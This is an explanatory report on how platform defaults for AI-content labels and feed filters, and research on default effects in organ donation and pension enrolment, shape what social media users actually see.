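# How default settings for AI labels and filters shape what people see

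## Where defaults enter the path from an AI post to a viewer

Social media platforms now carry a large volume of images, audio and video made with generative AI. TikTok alone had more than 1.3 billion labelled AI videos by November 2025, according to its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). Many platforms label AI content, and a smaller number let people reduce how much of it they see. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 18 had policies on disclosing or labelling AI content, but only four (DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv) let viewers control how much of it they saw. TikTok announced a test of such a control in November 2025.

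Each label and control has a default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. People tend to keep the default, so the company that chooses it decides much of what its typical user sees.

### Labels, filters and disclosures

An AI label is a notice to viewers that someone used AI to make or alter a post. The person posting can add it, usually with a switch on the upload screen (a creator-applied label), or the platform can add it based on signals in the file or its own detection (a platform-applied label). Neither kind changes what appears in the feed.

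A filter reduces the number of AI posts in a viewer's feed, perhaps to zero, and can do so without telling the viewer. Medium, a site for essays and articles, keeps fully AI-generated writing out of its algorithmic promotion, so readers there can see less of it without ever getting a notice. Conversely, a platform can label every AI video it finds and still recommend all of them.

A disclosure comes from the source of the words or pictures, such as a chatbot that opens by telling a customer it is software, or a journalist who says in a footnote that AI drafted part of the article. The chatbot's disclosure is about who the customer is talking to, and a conversation has no feed to filter. An author's disclosure can travel with a post, as a caption, a hashtag or text over the picture. Researchers often count the creator's switch as a disclosure too, but the switch sets a mark that the platform's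 software can act on, while the software may not be able to act on a sentence in a caption.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large audit of AI labels. The researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and checked 500 of them by hand. They did not count captions as labels, because many captions discuss AI in posts that show none and because people scrolling past may never read them. They did record marks inside the picture. Of the 141 posts they judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 carried such a mark, and in 14 of those the only mark was the small Gemini sign in a corner, which means little to anyone who does not know Google's logo. A filter that looks only for the platform's own label would let through a post whose author disclosed the use of AI only in the caption.

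### Naming a default

Defaults are usually described as "opt-in" or "opt-out". In organ donation, for example, nobody is a donor under an opt-in policy until they register, and everybody is a donor under an opt-out policy until they object. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* gives the standard account of a well-known experiment in which more people agreed to donate under opt-out. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, a popular summary of the same experiment, mistakenly attributes the higher rate to a default of "opt in". The mistake is easy to make because an "opt-in default" can mean either a default that people must opt into or one under which they are already in.

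AI content adds a second confusion, because users can opt in to either the content or a filter that reduces it. Someone who turns on TikTok's control opts in to a filter and opts out of some AI content. PC Gamer used the second sense when it warned that users would not be able to "opt out of seeing AI slop completely". *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) uses "opt-out" for something else, leaving the recommendation algorithm. A product manager who asks for "an opt-in default for AI content" could therefore get a product that hides AI content until users choose to see it, or one that shows it until they turn on a filter.

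The remedy is to name a default by what happens to someone who does nothing.

| Name | What a person who does nothing gets | Described by the filter | Described by the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-off default | AI posts appear like any others | Opt-in | Opt-out |
| Filter-on default | The platform reduces or hides marked AI posts | Opt-out | Opt-in |
| Active choice | A question that the person must answer | Neither | Neither |

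Where "opt in" and "opt out" appear in later sections, they refer to the filter.

Active choice means that the user must pick a setting and nothing is pre-selected. In a feed, this could be a screen that asks whether to show, reduce or hide AI videos and waits for an answer. *Nudging to donate organs* discusses the equivalent for donor registers, where everyone must decide at some point in life. The case for it there is that it tracks what people themselves judge best. The paper concedes that it is coercive, though a question about video feeds presumably weighs less on people than one about their organs. The platform still needs a default, with the filter on or off, for visitors without an account, who never see the question, and for people with old accounts, who may not see it for months.

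### One video, four settings

Suppose someone uses a video generator to make a realistic ten-second clip of water pouring down a city street, then posts it without comment. Four settings affect what a viewer sees of that clip.

The first default is the AI-label switch at upload, which is off unless the creator turns it on. If the creator leaves it off, by oversight or on purpose, the clip gets a label only if automatic detection catches it.

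Detection mostly relies on provenance signals, machine-readable information in a file that records how it was made. Some signals are metadata, such as the Content Credentials that many AI tools attach under the C2PA industry standard. Others are invisible watermarks, patterns in the image or sound that only matching software can read. Metadata in particular tends to be lost when people edit a file or upload it elsewhere.

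Signals of this kind can prove that a clip came from AI, but a clip without them may still be AI-generated. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told Fortune (2024) that Content Credentials exist for people who want to show that their work is authentic, and were never meant to identify all AI content. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TikTok released a tool that lets anyone upload a file and test it for TikTok's own watermark. If the test is negative, another company's generator may still have made the clip.

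Platforms do not always label AI posts, even when their signals are intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and 15 of the files carried signals that free checking tools could read. They made 59 uploads of these files across the four platforms. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads, or 61%. The team then downloaded what it could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, although the ones that OpenAI's and Google's checkers read had generally survived. The flood clip is therefore likely to be harder to identify on the second app than on the first.

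Some platforms also run classifiers, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. Classifiers can catch a clip with no signals left, but they can also wrongly label a real photograph as AI-made, so it matters whether creators can remove the label. YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its internal detection system, but not labels based on firmer evidence. TikTok does not let creators remove automatic labels at all.

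Together, these steps determine coverage, the share of AI-made posts that the platform has marked as AI-made. In the 2026 audit, 14 of the 43 deepfakes found under search terms such as "flood" and "war" carried a label. The sample is small, and the annotators counted only posts with clear signs of fakery, so they, like the platforms, probably missed the most convincing clips. Creators still added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the team could tell who had added them. A year earlier, the creators' share was much larger. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of the same two platforms, found only one label that the platform itself had added.

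A platform can put the label on the video itself or in the description, where a viewer has to tap once or twice to find it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. Creators and viewers usually have no say in the placement, so the platform decides it for them.

For a person scrolling at normal speed, a label in the description has about the same effect as no label. It may do harm if the posts around it carry visible labels, because people tend to take unlabelled content as genuine when other content is labelled. This tendency is called implied authenticity, and it could lead viewers to take the flood clip as genuine even though it is technically labelled. This doesn't affect filters, which can act on a mark that viewers never see.

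The filter-off and filter-on defaults refer to the setting for whether a feed shows, reduces or hides marked posts. Someone other than the viewer may control it. In November 2026, Pinterest gave parents a way to reduce the AI content in a teenager's recommendations. Abdullahi (2026) compared this control to a dimmer switch in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*.

Most controls of this sort reduce AI content rather than remove it. TikTok presented its own as a way to tailor the mix "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely", and Pinterest's first version offered to show "fewer" AI images in categories such as beauty and art. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, is an exception, with a search filter whose options are "Display" and "Hide". A single AI video can break a promise to show none, but users can't tell whether a promise to show less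 has been kept, because it specifies no amount and even a drop from thirty AI videos a day to twenty-eight would satisfy it.

A filter can hide only the AI posts that have been marked. If a platform has marked one AI video in three, hiding every marked video leaves the other two visible. If nobody has marked the flood clip, it passes through even the strictest filter. The outcome that matters is exposure, meaning what a person is actually shown, measured in posts or views. A user who picks "hide" may still see a good deal of AI content while believing that there is none. Filters also cover only parts of a platform. Pixiv describes its option as applying to search results, and TikTok's applies to the For You feed, so neither covers a clip that a friend sends by direct message.

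A viewer's change to a setting may not last. Some controls store the choice as a rule that holds until the viewer changes it, while others use it only as a signal to the recommendation system. Pinterest described its "see fewer" option as sending such a signal, and Medium's "Show less" button removes one story and retrains the algorithm. The system combines the signal with everything else it learns about the viewer, such as how long they look at a post, so the effect of their choice may fade without notice.

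A saved setting can also be lost if it is stored only on one phone and the person buys another, or if a menu redesign resets everyone's choices. The default then applies again, as if the person had never changed it. Resets can therefore inflate retention, the share of people who keep the setting they were given. A platform that resets choices every few months could report very high retention for its default, partly because it would be counting people who had changed the setting and never noticed that it had changed back.

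## How the main platforms set these defaults now

By default, the large social platforms mix AI posts in with everything else, and some of those posts carry a label. The platforms differ in where they put the label and in whether they offer a setting for seeing fewer AI posts. The table describes late 2026 except where it gives an earlier date.

| Service | Who marks AI posts | Where the mark appears | Filter for a person who does nothing | Where the viewer's control is |
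|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Creators and TikTok | On the video | Off | Settings, Content Preferences, Manage Topics |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | On the image, once opened (2025) | Off | Settings, by category, images only (2025) |
| YouTube | Creators and YouTube | On or just below photorealistic videos; otherwise in the expanded description | No filter exists | None |
| Instagram and Facebook | Creators and Meta | On the post or in its menu | No filter (mid-2025) | None (mid-2025) |
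| X | X (mid-2025) | On the post | No filter (mid-2025) | None (mid-2025) |
| Bluesky | Independent labelling services (2024) | On the post, for subscribers only | Off | Settings of each service the user subscribes to |

### Filters that users have to find

TikTok put its AI control in Manage Topics, a panel that already had sliders for more than ten subjects, such as dance and sports. ARY News' *TikTok now allows users to control AI-generated content on their feed* gives the route as Settings, then Content Preferences, then Manage Topics. Users can raise or lower the amount of AI content, so a fan of AI-generated history videos can turn it up. But one slider covers all AI content, so a viewer can't keep animated cats and cut fake news footage.

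Some TikTok users may not have the slider. TikTok announced it as a test in November 2025 and was still calling it a test on 10 March 2026 (TikTok, 2026). People outside the test had only general tools, such as keyword filters and the "not interested" button.

An unadjusted TikTok feed can contain a lot of AI video. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports on a study of 10,742 TikTok videos by Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. Kapwing classed 59% of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI slop, meaning low-quality AI content, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. A new account has no viewing history for the algorithm to use, so the figure describes someone's first days on the app better than a long-standing user's feed. It also depends on what Kapwing counts as slop.

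Pinterest added its switches for AI images in October 2025, a month before TikTok's announcement. They are in the recommendation settings, and each covers one category, such as beauty, art, fashion or home decor. Someone who wants to avoid AI images altogether must therefore change every switch, and categories without a switch are unaffected. The switches don't cover AI videos.

Pinterest does not ask creators to disclose their use of AI, according to Gao and colleagues. It relies on metadata and classifiers instead, and lets people appeal a wrong label. Appeals matter more on Pinterest than on a site that only labels, because a wrong label also keeps a real photograph out of the feeds of people who asked for fewer AI images.

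Bluesky leaves much of its labelling to outsiders. Since 2024, anyone has been able to run a labelling service there, and volunteers have used this to mark AI images. A user subscribes to a service and then chooses whether its labels should hide a post, put a warning on it or do nothing. Whoever runs the service chooses the default setting for new subscribers. People who have never heard of these services see none of their labels.

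### Labels without a filter

YouTube gives viewers AI labels but no way to filter by them. Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, suggests some workarounds, including switching off Shorts, paying for Premium to avoid AI-generated adverts, and installing a browser extension. All of these are imprecise, and switching off Shorts, for example, also removes the human-made ones.

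YouTube now places its AI label according to how realistic the video is. The label appears over the video on a photorealistic Short and just below the player on a longer photorealistic video. If the content is animated, clearly unrealistic or only slightly altered, the label is in the expanded description. Placement used to depend on the subject. Most videos had the label in the expanded description, but videos on topics such as health, news, elections and finance had a more prominent one on the video itself. A realistic AI video of someone baking bread could therefore have had its label only in the description, but viewers should now see it without expanding anything.

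YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, which announced the upload tool in 2024, limited required disclosure to content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. The requirement has never covered everything made with AI.

X asked even less of creators. Gao and colleagues found that in mid-2025 it had no rule requiring people to disclose AI content, although it described detecting and labelling some of it. They also found no setting that gave viewers control over AI content. By default, users therefore saw whatever the algorithm recommended, with AI labels only where X had added them or the poster had chosen to disclose the use of AI.

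### Services that turn AI content down

A few services reduce AI content without users asking. Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its public feed of short videos, according to Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. Deezer, a music service, has a similar policy for fully AI-generated songs. These policies go further than a filter that is on by default, because users have no way to bring the content back.

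Two search engines chose different defaults for filtering AI images. In July 2025, DuckDuckGo added an image search option to hide AI images, but left it off by default. Kagi, a paid search engine, by default ranks images lower if they come from sites with a high proportion of AI images, and it lets users exclude those sites completely.

Both filters work largely from lists of websites rather than from marks in the image files. They can catch an AI picture that has lost all its provenance signals if it is on a listed site. They miss AI pictures on ordinary shops and news pages, and they can also catch a human artist's work if the site hosting it is listed.

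In February 2026 Mozilla added a page of AI controls to its Firefox browser, with a single switch that blocks the browser's own AI features, such as the chatbot in the sidebar. The features stay available until the user turns the switch on. Mozilla said the choice would survive updates, which are one way people lose saved settings. The switch does not affect AI posts on the websites a person visits.

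### Meta's labels before December 2026

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has changed the wording and position of its AI labels since 2024. The original wording was "Made with AI". At that time Instagram required people to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images. Images got a label only if Meta's systems detected signs of AI in them.

Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs after light retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI tools had only edited, and kept it on the post itself for content that AI had generated. This addressed the photographers' complaint, but viewers scrolling past an AI-edited picture no longer saw a notice. In an August 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 60% of Instagram's labels were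 directly visible, which suggests that a good share were still in the menu. Meta says the "AI info" notice on adverts may also be either at the top or inside the menu.

In 2026 Meta's Instagram tested an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* pointed out that a company intent on building trust could turn the label on by default, require it, or throttle accounts that refused it. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, reported that by the end of August Instagram had decided to demote unlabelled profiles built around AI-generated people, but not other kinds of AI slop.

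### The rule of 2 December 2026

On 2 December Meta extended the penalty to individual posts on both Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. If Meta detects such a post without a label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post. The creator can make the post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing the use of AI, or ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake. The rule took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

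Still images are the biggest addition. Before December, a Meta help page gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label. A photorealistic version of that image now needs one. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that cartoons, other clearly stylised material and minor AI edits remain exempt.

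What happens when a creator doesn't disclose AI use depends on whether Meta detects it. Suppose someone uploads the flood clip from the previous section to Instagram and leaves the AI switch off. Previously, if Meta found signs of AI in the file, it could add its own label, and the clip could still be recommended. Meta reserved penalties for people who repeatedly failed to disclose. Now a detected clip is excluded from Explore, Reels suggestions and recommendations in the main feed until the creator acts, although followers can still see it, according to *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026). If Meta doesn't detect the clip, it circulates without a label, as before.

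Meta has kept the same default for the upload switch, but creators who leave it there for AI posts now risk losing more of their audience. The size of the loss depends on how much they rely on strangers seeing their posts. An account that gets most of its views from Reels suggestions could lose most of its audience for a post, while someone sharing AI pictures with a few dozen friends loses almost nothing and has little new reason to change the setting.

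Repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile or Page, so professional accounts have more to lose. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook is renaming its "AI creator" tag "AI-generated Page" and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without the tag.

Meta has also started to warn some creators before they post. Instagram and Meta's video app, Edits, now show a notice if a file carries signals of AI use. Creators who see the notice can't claim they overlooked the switch, but it only appears for files with readable signals, which are also the ones Meta is most likely to catch afterwards. There is some evidence that such reminders work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans AI-generated answers, tested a banner reminding people of the ban. Gao and colleagues quote its finding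 that moderators saw fewer posts flagged as AI-generated, while the rate at which people answered questions did not change significantly. However, Stack Overflow was discouraging AI posts altogether, and a creator who wants to pass off a fake as real has a stronger motive to ignore a notice.

Creators have worried that the label itself will reduce their reach, and Instagram says it will not. If creators don't believe Instagram, some will skip the label and hope to go undetected, and the rule will produce fewer labels than Meta expects.

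The rule could also put labels on the wrong posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warns that more enforcement could mean more false positives, and Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right". A photographer whose real picture has lost reach can request a review or falsely declare the picture AI-generated. If reviews are slow, the false declaration is the quicker way back into recommendations, particularly for news pictures that lose their value within hours. Anyone auditing creator-applied labels on Instagram from now on should allow for some that creators added to real pictures to regain reach.

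Viewers will probably see fewer unlabelled realistic fakes from accounts they don't follow, but not necessarily less AI content, because labelled posts remain fully eligible for recommendation and Meta has not added a filter alongside the rule. The result depends heavily on enforcement. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that enforcement will be effective and cites earlier reporting that Meta repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos depicting abuse.

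### The wider field in mid-2025

Gao and colleagues studied a wider set of 40 platforms, before most of the changes above. Of these, 27 explained how they governed AI content. Among the 18 with policies on disclosure or labelling, 14 had rules about disclosure by users who post. Two of the 14, Behance and Flickr, only encouraged disclosure, while OnlyFans and Pixabay required it for all AI content. Six, including YouTube, TikTok and the Meta platforms, focused on realistic material.

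Thirteen platforms stated that they added labels automatically. Only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal an AI label mistakenly applied to human-made work. Three stressed that users could not remove or override labels, and of those only Vimeo offered an appeal. Meta's new review process therefore offers something almost no platform offered eighteen months earlier, although Meta designed it mainly to address lost reach.

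None of the four platforms with controls for viewers was among the largest social networks, and Pinterest's control was still a planned experiment.

Platforms also defined AI content differently, and each filter depends on its platform's definition. TikTok's definition included anything that machine learning had generated or modified, while Pixiv's covered only work made entirely or mostly by AI. If an illustrator drew a figure by hand and let AI fill in the background, the picture could therefore meet TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's, and a viewer who chose "Hide" on Pixiv would still see it.

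Gao and colleagues worked from published pages, so their counts reflect what platforms promised. Platforms may label more or less than they announce. The researchers could also have missed rules in PDF files or on pages that blocked their software.

### How many people use the controls

Anyone choosing a default would benefit most from knowing what share of users have moved TikTok's slider or flipped one of Pinterest's switches. TikTok's November 2025 announcement includes the number of labelled videos but not the number of people using Manage Topics. Social Media Today, covering the launch, hoped that data on how many users were switching off AI content would eventually appear. It took the fact that both TikTok and Pinterest had added controls as a sign that audiences were less keen on AI content than developers had expected. That is plausible, but a company may add a control to answer critics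 even if it expects few people to use it.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts with an "AI info" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and measures how often the label appeared on a screen and how often someone acted on it, for instance by clicking to learn more. Meta counts a view whenever the app displays the label, whether or not anyone reads it. Clicks give some indication of curiosity, but clicking isn't a request for less AI content, and people who want less of it may never click.

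## How many people keep a default, and why

Platforms have published little about how many people change their AI settings, so a forecast has to start with defaults in other areas. Researchers have studied organ donation and workplace pensions most closely, because records show which option people ended up with under each default.

### Organ donors and pension savers

In an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Some began as non-donors and could opt in, some began as donors and could opt out, and the rest had to choose with no default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took one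 click, so effort can explain little of the gap between the opt-in and opt-out groups.

The active-choice figure shows which default came closer to what people wanted. Most people would donate if asked, which the opt-in figure didn't reflect. If only 45% had agreed to donate under active choice, the same 40-point gap between the defaults would have meant that the opt-out default was signing up people who would rather not donate. A test of an AI filter's default needs an active-choice group for the same reason.

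The gap was wider between countries. Johnson and Goldstein found that between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors in European countries with opt-in systems, against 86% or more in those with opt-out. Changing one's status there could mean forms, phone calls or letters. But more registered donors do not necessarily mean more transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors in how many organs people donate. Similarly, people may keep an AI content filter switched on without seeing much less AI content in their feeds.

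Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how staff joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, staff had to fill in a form or phone to join. After that, the company enrolled new staff automatically unless they declined. Among people with three to fifteen months' service, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired a year earlier. The company also let staff join sooner than before, but this seems to have made almost no difference by itself.

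Most people in both groups kept the company's default, with 86% of the new group staying in and 63% of the earlier group staying out. The effect of the default is the sum of these two rates minus 100, or 49 percentage points. If a platform announces that 90% of its users keep a filter-off default, readers can't calculate the default's effect without also knowing how many would keep a filter-on default. The choice of default would change the share of users with the filter on by 80 points if 90% would keep it on, but by only 5 points if 15% would. In the second case, most users want AI content left alone.

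Automatic enrolment also narrowed the differences between groups of staff. Under opt-in, membership ranged from 13% to 68% across pay bands. Under automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80% to 95%. Use of a filter that people have to find may be just as uneven, with most of its users being people who are comfortable in settings menus.

The company set the default contribution rate at 3% of pay. Three-quarters of the automatically enrolled members were still paying exactly that, although only about one in ten members of the earlier groups had chosen it. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new staff would have joined anyway at some other rate but stayed at 3% because it was the default. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues report a similar pattern at three large firms, where more than 85% of staff joined and tended to stay at a low default rate. Similarly, a platform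 that turns on a mild AI filter by default could lead people who would otherwise have chosen "hide" to settle for "reduce".

### The average across 58 datasets

The meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes/no choice, people picked an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default.

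The measure d, known as Cohen's d, expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that a study of money donated and a study of boxes ticked can go into the same average. For a yes/no choice the spread depends on the percentage itself, so Jachimowicz and colleagues converted percentages with an arcsine transformation. The formula is:

d = 2 arcsin(√p1) − 2 arcsin(√p2)

Here p1 is the share choosing the option under opt-out, p2 is the share choosing it under opt-in, and the angles are in radians. For the organ donation experiment:

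d = 2 arcsin(√0.82) − 2 arcsin(√0.42) = 2.27 − 1.41 = 0.86

The same d means a different number of percentage points at different starting levels. A d of 0.68 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 42% to 75% (33 points), or from 5% to 29% (24 points). Adding the same "27 points" to every opt-in rate is therefore a mistake, and with a starting rate of 80% it gives an impossible 107%.

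The average may also mislead for an AI filter in a deep menu, because studies that show people both options are a poor guide to a setting that few people open. If 5% of users turn the filter on when it is off by default, a d of 0.68 predicts that only 29% would keep it on when it is on by default. The other 71% would have gone into the settings to switch it off, which is hard to believe when most users have never seen the control. If instead 95% of users keep whichever default they get, the effect is 90 points, or a d of 2.24, which is above nearly everything in the published range.

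The 58 results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default reduced the choice it was meant to encourage. I², which estimates the share of this variation that is not due to chance, was 98%. It was still 92% after accounting for the features of each study and the mechanisms described below.

Whether a study ran online or offline, or in the laboratory or the field, made no detectable difference to the default effect, but consumer choices showed larger effects and environmental choices showed smaller ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that people hold firmer views about the environment than about products. An AI filter could resemble either kind of choice. For many viewers it is a minor preference about a free app, but an illustrator who thinks image generators steal from artists will treat it more like an environmental choice.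 Trials of social media content settings, covered in the next section, are a closer comparison than consumer or environmental choices.

### Endorsement, endowment and ease

Jachimowicz and colleagues take three explanations for default effects from earlier research.

Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. A new user who finds "Show less AI content" already switched on may conclude that the platform thinks AI content is poor, or that sensible people avoid it. Madrian and Shea thought many employees had mistaken the 3% rate for investment advice from their employer. The effect depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

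Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, and judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it. A viewer whose feed has always included AI-generated history videos would see turning on a filter as losing them, while a viewer who has had the filter on since joining would see turning it off as letting AI content in.

Ease is one reason people keep a default, because changing it takes both thought and action. To see less AI content on TikTok, a user must know that the slider exists, find it in the settings and decide how far to move it.

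To see which of these mattered, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. The default effect (d) was larger by 0.32 for each point on the endorsement scale, which ran from 0 to 2, and by 0.31 when endowment was present. Ease had no detectable effect. The ratings were subjective, though, and the endowment result weakened under a stricter statistical method.

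The result for ease probably reflects the studies more than real settings. Few of the experiments made opting out difficult, but real institutions sometimes do. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled interventions that went well beyond defaults and found that those that changed the effort involved had the largest average effect, at d = 0.52. Despite the wider scope, this finding is a reason not to dismiss ease based on the coders' ratings.

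When the setting is buried in a menu, ease should be the main reason people keep the default. Most people never reach the control, so retention should be high whether the filter starts on or off. Endowment also leads people to keep the default, and its effect probably grows as they get used to their feed. Endorsement should matter very little, because people can't take a setting as advice if they haven't seen it. A platform could therefore keep nearly all its users on either default, and the retention rate wouldn't show that they liked it.

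Endorsement should have its strongest effect when a sign-up screen has one option already ticked, because users can see what the platform has picked. Ease counts for less when changing the setting takes one tap, although a long sign-up process can tire people into accepting whatever is ticked. New users also have little to lose because they have no feed yet. Fewer people are therefore likely to keep the default than when the setting is buried in a menu, and their choice should depend more on how much they trust the company. If the platform shows the same screen to someone with a five-year-old account, being used to their current feed makes them less likely to accept a ticked option that would change it.

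### Whether publication bias inflates the effect

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. The main dispute concerns nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled about 450 effects from more than 200 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43.

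Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how bias might arise. The overall estimate fell to 0.04. The estimate was higher for what Mertens and colleagues called "structure" interventions, which change how the options are organised. *how well do nudges work*, a summary of the original paper, gives defaults as an example. The average for structure interventions fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for and against any effect was almost evenly balanced. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, this average was 0.23.

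Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They titled their paper *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* but made an exception for defaults. They based that exception on the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is only as strong as that paper.

Two analyses dated 7 September 2026 reopened the argument. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects were positive, which a bell curve centred near zero can fit only if many negative effects went unpublished. Instead, most nudges could have small positive effects and a few could have large ones. Without the bell-curve assumption, the blog estimates an average of 0.37 among positive results,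 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Because this estimate leaves out the negative results, it can't show how often nudges fail or backfire.

Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, keep the bell curve but also model researchers who adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant. They estimate the true average at 0.17, which they could not distinguish from zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a larger synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that also found an average indistinguishable from zero after correction. None of these analyses estimates defaults separately.

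Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the default studies on their own for publication bias. One test looks for gaps in the pattern of large and small studies and fills in the results that seem to be missing. It estimated that eight studies were missing, all with larger effects than average, and filling them in raised the estimated effect from 0.68 to 0.80. A second test found no significant sign of bias. They warn that such tests can mislead when results vary as much as these did. Nobody in the dispute has run the newer corrections on the default studies alone.

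Publication bias therefore casts doubt on the figure of 0.68, but much less on whether defaults matter. The 49-point gap in the pension result comes from one company's records of whole groups of staff, so it does not depend on how other studies are averaged. Large field records from similar settings are a better starting point for a forecast than the pooled number.

### Time to think, strong views and backfire

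White and colleagues argue that defaults work mainly when people decide quickly. They gave participants a ten-cent bonus to keep or donate to charity, with either "donate" or "don't donate" as the default. Some participants had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked. In the pooled data from their experiments, which included 2,359 people, 78% of those with two seconds donated when donating was the default and 33% when it was not. Without a time limit, the figures were 61% and 51%.

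Some people probably ran out of time before they could change the answer, which may explain part of the two-second result. The stakes were also tiny. Even so, the drop in the gap from 45 points to 10 is large, and one experiment used a sample representative of the US population. In that experiment, telling people about the time limit shrank the default's advantage from 65 points to 46, perhaps because the warning made them wary.

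Most staff in the pension case kept the default even though they had months to change it, but this isn't necessarily a counterexample, because many may never have sat down to decide. A person tapping through a sign-up process to reach the videos is probably closer to the two-second group than to the unhurried one. A separate screen that asks about AI content and explains the options would probably weaken its default.

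People with strong views also resist defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues expected this but lacked the data to test it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option, not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the team behind the 2019 meta-analysis, gives search engines as a contrasting example. More than 75% of searchers used Google at the time, which the article attributes in part to Google being the default in several browsers. Google paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars for that placement, which suggests that it expected many people to keep the default but doesn't show how many would have chosen Google anyway.

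People probably divide into those who dislike AI content, those who seek it out and a large group who don't much care. The first two groups will look for the setting, and the third will mostly keep the default. A platform that looked only at the average across all users could find that 80% kept the default and miss that nearly everyone who cared had switched.

Sometimes a default pushes people away from the option it selects. White and colleagues cite a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, in which 75% accepted when the default was not to vaccinate and 52% when it was to vaccinate. They also cite an experiment on product settings in which the default backfired among sceptical shoppers. If users believe that a platform leaves AI content on because it makes money from it, a pre-ticked "show AI content" box could lead some of them to choose "hide". A buried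 setting would not provoke that reaction, because they would never see the box.

### After the first year

A default can lose much of its effect even if nobody leaves it, because people under the other policy catch up. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 37% of recent hires under opt-in had joined the retirement plan, and a year later 49% had. Before the company introduced automatic enrolment, 61% of its whole workforce, including people with many years' service, were members. If 86% of automatically enrolled staff stay in, as Madrian and Shea assume, the gap between the two policies falls from 49 points to 37 after a year, and eventually to 25.

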